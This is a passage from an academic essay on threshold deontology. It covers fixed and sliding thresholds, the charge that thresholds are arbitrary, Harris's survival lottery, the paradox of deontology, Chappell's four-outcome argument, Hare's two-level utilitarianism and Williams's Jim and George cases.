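Here k is the weight of a wrong the agent commits relative to an equal harm she fails to prevent, and it is well above 1.

We can compare the two versions by measuring everything in deaths, so that killing someone has a seriousness of 1. Suppose breaking someone's finger is a thousandth as serious as killing them, torturing someone to death is twice as serious as killing them, and T and k are both 1,000.

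| Wrong to the victim | Seriousness (W) | Lives needed on the fixed version | Lives needed on the sliding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a finger | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Killing | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Torturing to death | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The fixed version handles minor wrongs badly. It forbids breaking one person's finger to save 999 lives. Lowering T to 1 would solve that problem, but would also permit killing one person to save one other. A defender could reserve the fixed threshold for the gravest constraints and weigh minor wrongs in some other way, though she would then have to say which constraints are grave enough. The sliding version fits ordinary judgments better. The encyclopedia's example is that much less is needed to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby, and Brennan makes the same point about punching someone's nose and killing him. (Moore and Brennan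 have also argued that prerogatives have thresholds.)

### Why this number and not another

Neither version fixes the value of T or k. Why should it take 1,000 lives to justify torturing an innocent person, rather than 900 or 2,000? Alexander thinks thresholds are an arbitrary addition to deontology, an objection Ellis had already worked out in detail.

Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist says that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. She therefore seems committed to saying that the murder becomes right at some particular number of hostages. But any choice of number seems arbitrary, and the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary. These four claims are inconsistent,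 so she must give up at least one.

Ellis thinks the number has to be arbitrary because the considerations on each side are incommensurable. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, while the reason to save the hostages is that it would achieve the goal of fewer deaths. He contrasts this with a driver who speeds on deserted roads to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. We may disagree about how serious an emergency has to be to excuse speeding, but we know what kind of thing to argue about, because speed limits exist to protect life and limb and the driver was trying to protect a life. In the murder case, the constraint and the reason for breaking it share no such purpose.

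One could reply that a wise person could judge where the threshold lies. Ellis answers that judgment must be based on something, and nobody has said what the wise person would consider. One could also say that there is a precise number but we don't know it. Ellis finds this kind of claim intelligible about abortion, where someone might believe that a fetus becomes a person at a precise moment we can't identify. But if the murder becomes right at Act 27, it is hard to imagine what more we could learn about 27 deaths that would explain why.

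A third proposal, which resembles Michael Walzer's account of supreme emergency, is that murder remains wrong even at Act 400 but the agent has to commit it anyway. Ellis points out that this leaves a similar problem, since we still need to know at which act the agent first has to commit a wrong murder.

The most popular reply is that the boundary is vague. No particular number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, the early acts in Ellis's series may be clearly wrong and the late ones clearly right, with no first right act between them. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) would support this reply. In one of its examples, amputating someone's arm is impermissible to save one life and permissible to save a billion, with borderline cases between them. Schoenfield argues that if moral facts hold independently of how we think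 and talk, the vagueness in such cases must belong to morality itself and can't come merely from loose language or our ignorance. If so, it isn't clear that a sharp threshold exists. She argues by eliminating the alternatives and doesn't separately defend the idea that the world itself can be vague, which many philosophers reject.

Even if Schoenfield is right, vagueness answers only half of the objection. It explains why the threshold has no exact number, but not why the vague range lies around 50 lives rather than 50,000. Ellis had already made this point. Any exact line between red and orange is arbitrary, but the range in which we draw it isn't, because people widely agree about which things are red. For murder, we also need a reason for the range.

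Two recent papers suggest other ways to make a sharp threshold easier to accept, though neither helps us find it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) addresses a similar complaint about the line between persons and other animals, and also rejects the answer that the line is merely vague. It argues instead that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences depend on how far a being lies from the line. A threshold deontologist could say something similar. If the threshold were 1,000, killing one person to save 999 would be only slightly wrong and killing one to save a million would be clearly right, so the line's exact position would matter less. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, argue that a sharp cut-off may result from a gradual decline in resilience, which is roughly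 how well a verdict withstands changes in the circumstances. The ban on killing might be very resilient when five lives are at stake and barely hold when 999 are, so it would be less surprising if one more life changed the verdict.

Defenders of thresholds also point out that we accept somewhat arbitrary cut-offs elsewhere, especially in law. Ellis agrees that a legislature could sensibly choose one. Lawmakers can work out roughly where the limit should be from the law's purpose, then pick a number within that range. He even suggests that we think of moral requirements as having the same aims as law but covering what the state can't conveniently enforce. A deontologist can't easily accept this view, because if the ban on killing is justified by some further aim, killing isn't wrong simply because of what it is.

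In his thesis, Cook tries to locate thresholds by asking what people believe. He replaces the single number with a range. In Ellis's series, murder might be wrong below Act 50, optional between Acts 50 and 100, and obligatory above Act 100. Cook puts the lower boundary where people's intuitions, on average, become unclear, and the upper boundary where they become clear again. He calls this a democratic solution and would apply it separately to each culture. Psychologists have begun to ask people where their judgments switch.

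Ellis had an answer to this in 1992. He thought that if everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, their agreement would be a mystery and would not settle what is right. A person must also be able to criticize the morality of her own group. If a society cared so little about foreigners that its members would readily kill one to save three citizens, Cook's method would apparently place their threshold at three. Cook wants thresholds to be high and believes that most cultures would agree, but he admits that he has no data to support this.

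I think Ellis's argument is weakest where Ellis infers that considerations of different kinds have no common scale. A promise to meet someone for lunch and a stranger's need for help are also considerations of different kinds, but we know that saving a drowning child matters more than being on time and that picking up a dropped glove usually doesn't. We can be sure of both judgments without a formula for the cases in between. The same may be true of killing one person to save five and killing one to save a million. Ellis does show, however, that threshold deontologists have no explanation of where the change occurs. Thomas Nagel once suggested that the deaths of 50 innocent people might be enough to override the ban on murder, while others use examples with a thousand deaths or the destruction of a city, so the theory doesn't help someone decide whether to kill one person to save 300.

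### One life short of the threshold

Alexander also objects to what the view implies just below the threshold. Suppose that saving 1,000 lives is enough to justify killing an innocent person, and that 999 people are trapped in a building with a bomb. Nobody may kill to save them. But if someone lures one more person into the building, 1,000 people will be at risk, and he may then kill an innocent person to save them. The newcomer leaves the building unharmed, yet putting him briefly in danger seems to have made the killing permissible.

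A threshold deontologist can reply that the plan should be judged as a whole. The newcomer wasn't going to die until the agent lured him in, so compared with doing nothing, the plan prevents 999 deaths, which is too few to justify the killing. The plan is therefore wrong, although its second act would be permissible by itself. In the related problem of the two skiers, each shot was permissible by itself but the pair was not.

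The reply works less well once the agent has already lured the newcomer in, because 1,000 people will now die unless he kills someone. If he may kill, he has gained a permission by his own wrongdoing. If he may not, 1,000 people die whom he would have been allowed to save if the last of them had wandered in by accident. Thomson thought that a surgeon who had poisoned his five patients gained no permission to kill a sixth person to save them, and a threshold deontologist could likewise refuse to count dangers that the agent has created. But a stranger who found the 1,000 people trapped would still be allowed to kill someone to save them.

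In another version, nobody schemes. Suppose the threshold is 1,000. A thousand people are trapped, and a firefighter gets one of them out through a window. Only 999 are now at risk, so it is no longer permissible to kill an innocent person to save them, and they die. Without the firefighter's rescue, all 1,000 would have lived. This apparently absurd result only draws attention to something the theory implies anyway, which is that 999 people must be left to die even if killing one person would save them. A reader who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer a lower threshold. If she finds the deaths allowed just below any threshold unacceptable, she has a reason to reject constraints altogether.

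### Reasoning above the threshold

It is also unclear what an agent may do once the stakes reach the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether she should then calculate as an ordinary consequentialist would, give extra weight to what she does herself, or do something else.

Suppose again that the threshold for killing is 1,000 lives and that exactly 1,000 people are at risk. If ordinary consequentialism applies at that point, the agent may kill as many as 999 innocent people to save them, since one fewer person will die. But if only 999 people had been at risk, she could not have killed even one. It is very hard to believe that one more person in danger could raise the number she may kill from zero to 999.

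The sliding version avoids this result if every victim adds to the total wrong. Killing one person then requires that 1,000 others be at risk, killing two requires 2,000, and killing ten requires 10,000. Moore's image of the dam suggests another answer. An overflowing dam still holds back the water below its top, so perhaps only the harm above the threshold should count. An agent could then kill ten people to save 1,020, but not to save 1,005, because only five of those lives are above the threshold.

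Moore later argued that the reasoning doesn't change at the threshold. He makes the case in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in *Moral Puzzles and Legal Perplexities*, Hurd's collection about Alexander's work. In everyday cases, he says, a deontological obligation defeats good consequences because the more stringent obligation wins. The more stringent obligation also wins in a catastrophe, but there it is the obligation to prevent the harm. If he is right, thresholds follow from how obligations always compete, and are not an ad hoc addition to save deontology from counterexamples. But Moore accepts that stringency then needs a definition that doesn't assume the answer. If the more stringent obligation just means the one that wins, his account explains nothing.

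### The match with a weighted consequentialism

If obligations always compete in strength, threshold deontology begins to look like a kind of consequentialism. According to the encyclopedia, the sliding version can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that attaches extra weight to the agent's own acts. The encyclopedia traces this idea to a 1982 paper by Amartya Sen.

The proof is short. Imagine a consequentialist who counts any wrong that she commits as k times as bad as it would otherwise be. If she breaks the constraint, the outcome contains her own wrong, which she counts as k × W. If she keeps it, the outcome contains the harm H, which she counts at its ordinary value. Breaking the constraint gives at least as good an outcome when

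k × W ≤ H,

which is exactly the condition in the sliding version. If k is 1,000, she counts killing one person as the equivalent of 1,000 deaths, so she refuses to kill one to save five but agrees to kill one to save 2,000. The fixed version can be matched in the same way, by counting every breach, large or small, as a harm of size T.

The match is not quite complete because, when killing would give the better outcome, a consequentialist normally says the agent must kill, whereas a threshold deontologist might say only that she may. Cook's range, in which the agent is free to do either, doesn't fit the formula.

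The two theories also disagree about Thomson's poisoner. If his own wrongs count a thousandfold, letting his five patients die is as bad as 5,000 deaths, because he will have murdered them, while killing a sixth person to save them is only as bad as 1,000. The weighted theory therefore requires him to kill the sixth person, but the threshold theory forbids it, since five lives are far below the threshold. To make the theories agree, the consequentialist must give extra weight only to the wrong the agent would be doing now, and not to wrongs he has already set in motion.

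With that amendment, the two theories can agree about every such case. Some philosophers would conclude that threshold deontology is really a form of consequentialism, but one could instead conclude that the weighted theory is really a form of deontology. Consequentialists usually hold that everyone should have the same aims, so that if fewer murders would be better, we all have a reason to bring that about. The weighted theory gives each of us a different aim, which is above all not to commit murder ourselves. Most consequentialists find this feature of deontology hard to justify. The theories also explain their verdicts differently. A deontologist says that killing the one would wrong *him*, and that he would have a complaint nobody else has. If a consequentialist says only that his death would make the outcome worse, she hasn't explained why the complaint belongs to him.

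### Whether the view still counts as deontology

Saul Smilansky argued in a 2003 article that deontologists cannot be moderate. In his example, terrorists will destroy a major city unless someone punishes an innocent person. Smilansky accepted that we might be right to punish that person, but insisted that we wouldn't be doing so as deontologists, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". In his view, someone who cares about constraints up to a point, and about consequences beyond it, holds two kinds of principle and should be called a pluralist. He thought the label "moderate deontologist" hides how divided ordinary morality is.

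Cook replies that constraints still dominate the theory, because thresholds are so high that a moderate and an absolutist will give the same advice in nearly every real situation, and a moderate will usually follow constraints without thinking about consequences. He concedes that a low threshold would prove Smilansky's point. If constraints mattered only four times as much as consequences, he would hesitate to call the theory deontological. On Nagel's figure of 50 deaths, however, the ratio would be about 50 to 1, which Cook considers high enough. One could fairly ask him, as Ellis asked about murder, at what ratio a theory becomes deontological.

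Cook also argues that the constraint still matters above the threshold. Punishing the innocent man to save the city would be right overall, but it would still wrong him, and whoever did it should perhaps make amends. Below the threshold, Cook thinks you do nothing wrong in any respect if you let people die because saving them would require a murder. This is harder to accept when the number of deaths is one short of the threshold than when only two people die.

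Johnson agrees that a constraint survives above its threshold, but thinks Cook hasn't explained how, or why a deontologist should want thresholds. She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a very efficient charity. Janik finds a bomb that will kill 10,001 people and can stop it only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Johnson assumes both are required to act. We would admire Claudia for giving the money eagerly and with pride, but we would worry about Janik's character if he felt the same way about removing the detonator.

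Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt and anguish with some pride at having done what was necessary. Ordinary remorse would imply that he should have acted differently, and mere regret would not reflect that he deliberately killed someone. For Johnson, the fact that tragic remorse is appropriate shows that the constraint still applies. She offers this as an answer to Alexander, who complained that threshold deontology turns people into resources for others once the numbers are large enough. It might not satisfy Alexander, because the bystander dies whatever Janik feels, and Janik's feelings make no difference to whether he may kill him.

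Johnson's argument for having thresholds at all begins from respect for persons. Respect rules out doing certain things to people, but Johnson thinks it also requires us to acknowledge everyone our choice will affect. We sincerely acknowledge someone only if there is at least some situation in which her fate would change our decision. An absolutist can say that he has considered the 10,001 people, but once he sees that saving them requires a killing, nothing about them can affect what he does. Johnson adds that a person can have dignity in two ways: others may not do certain things to her, and they may not allow her to suffer certain harms. A threshold reduces the first kind of protection a little and increases the second.

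This is a better answer to Smilansky than Cook's, because it derives both the constraint and its limit from a single deontological idea. But an absolutist can meet her condition as she states it, because the 10,001 people would change his decision in many situations, such as any in which he could save them without killing anyone. Johnson needs the stronger claim that they must be able to change it even when the only way to save them is to break the constraint, which absolutists deny. She also admits that respect for persons doesn't determine where the threshold lies, and leaves that to reflective equilibrium.

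## The view that only the outcome finally counts

Threshold deontologists struggle to explain why a constraint stops applying at one number of deaths rather than another. Consequentialists reply that there is no special number, because the constraint is not fundamental. In their view, the ban on killing is a rule that usually saves lives, and in a catastrophe case following it would let so many people die that nobody can overlook the loss. They argue that someone who would kill one person to save a million already accepts that the number of lives saved can justify killing, and they ask why saving five would not justify it too.

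The fact that a constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake is weak evidence by itself that the constraint isn't basic, because something can matter in its own right and still be outweighed. Most consequentialists think pain is bad in itself, yet they would inflict some pain to prevent much more. A deontologist can likewise hold that killing is wrong in itself and that a million deaths outweigh the wrong. Consequentialists therefore need another reason to doubt that constraints are basic. They have argued that the people who die because others keep a constraint have a complaint, and that it is odd to refuse to break a constraint once when doing so would prevent several breaches of it.

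### The survival lottery

The British philosopher John Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), builds a policy on that complaint. He imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Y needs a new heart, Z needs new lungs, and the hospital has neither. The doctors say they can do nothing, but Y and Z answer that the doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person, A.

The doctors object that A is innocent. Y and Z reply that they are innocent too, since they have diseased organs but have done nothing to deserve death. They think that a rule that protects A and lets them die prefers the lives of the lucky to those of the unlucky. The doctors might add that a person is responsible for a death only if he ought to have prevented it by the means he had, and that a doctor ought never to kill. Y and Z accept the first claim but say that the doctors assume the answer in the second,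 because the dispute is about whether to kill one person to save two.

Y and Z propose that everyone receive a number, since they agree that letting doctors snatch passers-by off the street would spread terror and give doctors far too much power. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and no natural death has supplied the organs, a central computer picks a suitable donor at random, and the doctors kill that person. The scheme doesn't help patients who ruined their own organs by heavy smoking or drinking. If the lottery would keep too many old people alive, programmers can adjust the draw to maintain a good spread of ages. Harris expects that officials would soon describe the killing euphemistically, as citizens "giving life" to others.

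Suppose that 4,000 people a year die for lack of organs in a country of ten million, and that each donor could save four of them. Doctors would kill 1,000 people to save the 4,000, so the average person's yearly risk of either dying for lack of an organ or being killed as a donor would fall from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. But someone whose organs will last until she is ninety gains nothing from the lottery and takes on a new risk of early death. The scheme improves everyone's odds of survival only while nobody knows who will fall ill.

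The lottery also depends on the assumptions that recipients would live about as long and as well as the donors would have, that no artificial organs are available, and that every life counts equally. Above all, a doctor who lets two patients die must be as responsible for their deaths as he would be for killing A. Foot would deny this, since she thought the duty not to injure was stricter than the duty to aid. Harris challenges such opponents to name a morally relevant difference between killing and letting die.

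One candidate is intention. Harris (1978) reports an objection from J. G. Hanink, who argued that Y and Z can't have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, whereas a physician can fail to save them without seeking theirs. In 1975 Harris had already had Y and Z reply that they don't want A dead, only a couple of his organs, and would be delighted if artificial ones would do. This reply is no better than the potholers' excuse in Foot's cave case. It also concedes everything a defender of the means principle needs, because her objection is to taking A's organs without his consent.

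### Fear, bad habits and being left alone

People might live in fear of being selected by the lottery. Harris replies that the chance of selection could be lower than the chance of dying on the roads, which few of us worry much about. Seizing unwilling donors would distress everyone involved, but so do deaths from organ failure, and the lottery would reduce the total number of deaths. These replies work if the objection is only about the amount of fear. They don't address the concern of someone who minds the size of the risk less than living where officials may lawfully kill her.

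Harris asks us to imagine another planet whose inhabitants run the lottery and recognize no absolute right to life or to freedom from interference. They might regard a man who fled when his number came up as a murderer. Harris thinks we could respect their morality, and that it would not be obviously more cruel than ours. He admits, though, that many people feel nobody should have to give up his life for others, even under a scheme that improves his own prospects. He considers the right of self-defense the most promising objection to the lottery. Y and Z respond that they have this right too, and that if doctors leave them to die so that others survive, those others survive through their deaths.

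That response fails because self-defense is a right to repel a threat, and A threatens nobody. If he stays at home, Y and Z are just as badly off as if he had never been born. To justify killing him, they need a claim on his body, which is much more than a right to protect their own bodies.

Some critics would accept a lottery confined to the sick. The doctors could give Z's heart to Y, or Y's lungs to Z, so that one of the two patients survives and A is unharmed. Y and Z say that this treats the unlucky as a class whose lives matter less. Telling them that they are going to die anyway does not answer their objection, because under the full lottery they would have the same chance of living as everyone else.

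Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, proposed making the scheme voluntary. People who understood the risks could join a mutual benefit society, and only members could donate or receive organs. Anyone who valued being left alone could stay out. Singer found it hard to see how a member who had consented could complain of unfairness, though a deontologist might ask whether surgeons may hold a member to the agreement after he changes his mind.

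Singer agreed with Harris about killing and letting die, but he thought the lottery would fail for a utilitarian reason. People who could replace their hearts with healthier ones would have less reason to look after their own. Healthy members would also be more likely to die as donors, because worn-out organs are of little use to others. Harris wanted to exclude people who had caused their own illness, but Singer argued that nobody could draw the line. Sugar, eggs, meat, careless driving, coal mining and a stressful job may all contribute to organ failure. The organizers would have to either let careful members be killed to save careless ones or regulate nearly every part of members' lives, which Singer imagined would lead to a criminal trade in foods such as cake.

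This is a good reason not to set up the lottery, but it can't be why most people object to it. If every patient had an inherited disease that no diet could prevent, Singer's objection would no longer apply, but few readers would want the lottery even then.

### One killing to prevent five

Deontologists face a harder case than the lottery when the alternative to a killing is more killings, rather than deaths from disease. Suppose five people are each about to murder someone, and you can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person yourself. Deontologists say you may not. But if murder is so bad that nobody may commit it, surely five murders are worse than one. This is the paradox of deontology, the puzzle of why it should be wrong to break a constraint once to prevent several breaches of it.

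*The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) divides the paradox into two problems. First, it seems irrational to condemn an act and yet refuse to minimize acts of that kind. Second, even if a deontologist can name a value that explains her refusal, it seems morally inappropriate to care about that value when several people face the same harm she refuses to inflict on one.

Many deontologists reply that moral constraints apply to each agent separately. A mother must feed her own child, and she doesn't fulfill that duty by letting him go hungry so that two neighbors will feed theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a personal duty cannot be traded off against what other people will do. But your own later acts raise the same problem. If you knew that you would commit five murders next week unless you committed one today, a personal duty to minimize your own murders would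 require you to commit today's. So the duty has to apply to what the agent is doing now, as it does for Thomson's repentant poisoner. This makes the position consistent, but Bruns thinks it doesn't solve his second problem, because the agent still seems too concerned with her own record while five people die.

Other deontologists deny that wrongs to different people add up. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, illustrates this with headaches. If I give Juan a severe ten-minute headache to spare five others a mild one of the same length, nobody escapes a mild fifty-minute headache, because no single person would have had it. In the same way, nobody suffers five murders. The encyclopedia's objection is that the reasoning applies equally to harms, with results that few deontologists will accept. If five deaths are no worse than one because no one person dies five times, the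 bystander has no reason to turn the trolley away from the five, or to refrain from turning it toward them if it were heading for the one.

Kamm developed the third reply, which concerns the victim's status. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm her for a greater good. If you refuse to kill the sixth person, five people die, but their murderers had no permission to kill them, so their status is intact. If you were permitted to kill him, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill whenever it prevents more killings. Shelly Kagan objected that people would then have another status worth having, since others would be permitted to do more to save them. Bruns defends a version of Kamm's view on which our moral standing takes priority over what happens to us. He doesn't expect to persuade a committed utilitarian and aims only to show that constraints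 are coherent.

On that limited question the status reply does better than the others, because it explains what refusing to kill protects without claiming that refusing leads to fewer wrongs. But it does not show that people have this status. Portmore also notes that inviolability comes in degrees. A person is more inviolable if others may murder them only to save at least 1,000 lives than if saving 999 is enough. The appeal to status is therefore compatible with thresholds but does not help in choosing one.

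### Chappell's new paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell, a consequentialist at the University of Miami, has tried to derive a contradiction from the puzzle. *The Cost of Constraints* (Chappell 2021) compares four possible endings to the story of the five murderers.

| Outcome | What the agent does | People murdered |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and so stops the other murders | 1 |
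| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the other murders, but they happen anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun, while the other murders go ahead | 6 |

Chappell assumes that an agent should prefer a permissible act to a wrong one, and that bystanders should share this preference. A deontologist who accepts both must prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. She should also think Failed Prevention no worse than Six Killings, because the same people die in both and the agent in Failed Prevention at least meant well. Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by one ordinary murder.

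We can put these preferences on a scale where one ordinary murder counts as 1. If Five Killings is at 0, Six Killings is at −1, and Failed Prevention is at −1 or higher. One Killing to Prevent Five has to be below 0. The gap between it and Failed Prevention is therefore smaller than

0 − (−1) = 1.

Constraints therefore imply that, once the agent has killed his victim, whether the other five people live or die matters less than one ordinary murder. This is very hard to believe, because the first victim is dead in both outcomes and nothing counts in favor of the extra deaths. *Preference and Prevention* (Chappell 2022) concludes that we must reject constraints because they are incompatible with taking their violations seriously.

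Kieran Setiya, whose 2018 work supplied the assumption about bystanders, had defended the preference for Five Killings. He argued that when the only way to save people is to kill an innocent person, their situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, so "the damage has been done". Chappell answers that if that were so, rescuing them would achieve very little, which anyone saved from being murdered would dispute.

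Deontologists can answer the argument by rejecting its assumption about bystanders and holding that everyone else may hope the agent kills, even though he must not. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* and reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper ended up endorsing it. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because its reviewers thought the view was obviously standard.

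Chappell thinks quiet deontologists are committed to more than they realize. He imagines a version of Footbridge in which a robot will push the man if a majority of onlookers vote for it. One onlooker is a utilitarian, and the rest are quiet deontologists. They won't vote to push, since that might make them complicit, but they want the robot to push, so they have no reason to vote against it. They should therefore abstain and let the utilitarian decide. In Transplant, the quiet view implies that a nurse who finds the surgeon about to cut up the young man should hope the surgeon succeeds, though most people think she should stop him.

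A deontologist could also deny that all four outcomes belong on one scale. Before the agent acts, we should want him to respect the constraint. Once he has killed, we should want his plan to work, as strongly as we ever want five people to live. These attitudes concern different questions, so we can hold both without combining them into a single ranking. Chappell would reply that a benevolent observer can still compare the outcomes as wholes. If so, the deontologist has to explain why those comparisons should not guide what she hopes for.

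### What consequentialists say about Transplant

Chappell's argument challenges constraints, but consequentialists still have to explain why almost everyone condemns the surgeon. Some, like the weighted consequentialist, build the condemnation into their theory of what is good. In Portmore's version, each agent ranks not using people as mere means above reducing how often people are used that way overall. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, objects that this undercuts what made consequentialism compelling. Consequentialism was attractive because it judged acts by their outcomes and so removed the distinction between killing and letting die, which the revised theory brings back.

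The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare kept the theory unchanged and explained the condemnation. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he separated two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, we work out what would be best for everyone, counting each person's preferences equally. Only an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do this reliably. Human beings have little time and poor information, and they easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. So Hare argued that in daily life we should think at the intuitive level, following firm, fairly simple rules and feeling horror at the thought of breaking them. We select these rules by critical thinking, because people who hold them tend to do the most good.

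Hare discusses a hospital case much like Transplant, in which a tramp whom nobody knows comes in from the cold and his organs could save two patients. He thinks that in a realistic version the doctors can't be sure that the operations will work or that nobody will find out, and a policy of killing visitors would do great harm. If we stipulate that none of these problems arise, our horror remains, but he thinks it developed to guide us through ordinary life and is no guide to fantastic cases. Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, similarly argues that someone considering a kind of act that usually ends in disaster is seldom justified in believing that his own will be the exception.

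Hare's theory also suggests where a threshold might come from. Suppose that officials who believe they must kill one person to save *n* others are right only one time in a hundred, and that otherwise the killing saves nobody. On average, each killing takes one life and saves *n*/100, so it does more good than harm only when *n* is above 100. Any damage to public trust raises the threshold. This calculation provides a reason for choosing a particular number, and Ellis said deontologists lacked such a reason. However, the threshold depends on the risk of error. The surgeon in Transplant can't fail, so his threshold is very low, and Hare's critical thinker must conclude that the surgeon should operate.

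Critics complain that such a theory is unfalsifiable, because its defender can blame the reader's upbringing whenever a verdict looks monstrous. That charge is too strong, since consequentialism has a definite implication about the surgeon, and a reader is free to reject the theory because of it. Hare denies only that the reader's reaction is good evidence. But he has to apply the same standard to judgments that favor his side. If horror at the surgeon isn't evidence because the case is fantastic, then neither is our conviction that someone should kill one person to save a million, and a consequentialist can't use catastrophe cases to show that constraints were never basic. Hare could accept this, because he thought that utilitarianism followed from the logic of moral words such as "ought". Few philosophers now accept that derivation, and a consequentialist who gives it up will need to trust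 some intuitions.

The other charge is secrecy. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, concluded that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this doctrine should be kept fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams called the result "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial administrators who ruled people by principles they did not disclose to them. Hare's version needs no such ruling class, since everyone thinks at both levels and anyone may know why the rules are there. Chappell's *Deontic Fictionalism* (2023) likewise argues openly that people who value the protection of firm norms in practice needn't give up consequentialism as a theory. His *The abusability objection* (2023) also questions whether a theory is any less plausible because people would do better not to believe it. The harm that comes from believing a theory doesn't show that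 the theory is false.

Openness is risky, however, because a surgeon who knows that his horror of killing patients is only a useful habit may wonder, when he has five dying patients and a healthy one, whether he has met the exception. His patients are safe only if the habit is strong enough to stop him even when he is sure he has. Hare wanted it to be that strong. But then a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon who refuses in Thomson's case does the wrong thing, even though he is a good doctor with the right character.

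## The view that every option is wrong

Some philosophers think that it can be wrong to kill one person and also wrong to let the others die. Absolutists, threshold deontologists and consequentialists all assume instead that at least one act is permissible in any emergency, and they argue about which one it is. If every option can be wrong, someone who asks only which act is permitted will miss much of what matters about the choice.

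### Jim and the twenty captives

Bernard Williams invented the best-known case in this debate for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, wanders into a small South American town where soldiers have tied up twenty villagers. The captain is about to have them shot to deter protests against the government. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

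Williams thought a utilitarian would have to say that Jim should obviously shoot, and he objected mainly to the word "obviously". Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. For them it makes no difference that the twenty would die because of Pedro's decision. Williams replied that Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

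Williams used a second case to explain what he meant by integrity. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job researching it, and if George refuses, a more zealous man will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this was wrong because people build their lives around commitments like George's, and it is absurd to expect a man to drop one whenever other people's plans change the calculation. Integrity in this sense is a connection between what someone does and the convictions he lives by. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tried in much of his work to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

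A utilitarian might accuse Jim of squeamishness, since his distress matters very little compared with nineteen lives. Williams agreed that the distress would count for almost nothing if it were only an unpleasant experience. But Jim's distress expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should shoot, and left the reasons largely open. He asked how far our objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, and whether it matters that the captives are standing in front of Jim. Two other features of the case support his verdict. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the captives want Jim to accept the offer. In Transplant, the young man would have lived and has refused to give up his life. Few people would condemn Jim for shooting,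 so his case is poor evidence that every option can be wrong, though it is better evidence that someone can choose rightly and still have something serious to answer for.

Earlier in the same essay, Williams described a more radical outlook. Someone might find certain situations "so monstrous" that he would think it insane to expect moral reasoning to yield an answer in them, and insane, or at least frivolous, to spend time working out what he would do. A utilitarian recognizes no such limit and will compare even massacring seven million people with massacring seven million and one. Williams wanted readers to take this outlook seriously, but he didn't argue that it was correct or apply it to Jim.

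This differs from Anscombe's refusal to discuss catastrophe cases, because she had no doubt that killing the innocent was forbidden in them. The man Williams described thinks that no answer exists and that what happens can no longer matter morally. The second claim is hard to accept, because it still matters a great deal to the extra person whether he dies.

### Moral blind alleys

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) gave a reason to think both options could be wrong. He distinguished utilitarian reasons, which concern what will happen, from absolutist reasons, which concern what we do to people. He thought we should respect absolutist restrictions unless the utilitarian case for breaking them is overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. When it is, an agent may have no choice but to do something terrible, but he still can't claim to be justified.

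Nagel tried to explain this by asking what an agent could say to his victim. A rescuer who leaves one person on a sinking ship can tell him that she has to save the others, but a torturer can't decently tell a prisoner that he needs the names of the prisoner's confederates and is pulling out his fingernails to get them. Nagel admitted that a utilitarian would be willing to say even that. He answered that this would justify the act to the world at large, whereas someone who treats another person horribly may owe a justification to that person in particular. He said this suggestion needed much more development. If it is right, putting more lives at stake won't supply the missing justification, because the number of people at risk is not a fact about the victim. But the more people will die if the agent refuses, the harder it is to believe that he may refuse.

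Nagel called this position a moral blind alley. People often get into one through their own fault, as when a man becomes engaged to two women and has to break his promise to at least one of them. It is more disturbing to think that the world, or someone else's actions, could put an innocent person in the same position. Nagel argued only that this is possible, and he allowed that principles not yet worked out might resolve every such conflict.

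### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, took up Nagel's dilemma but concluded that one of the options is right and that the agent who takes it is still guilty. He named the problem after Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) introduces a collection of papers marking the fiftieth anniversary of Walzer's essay.

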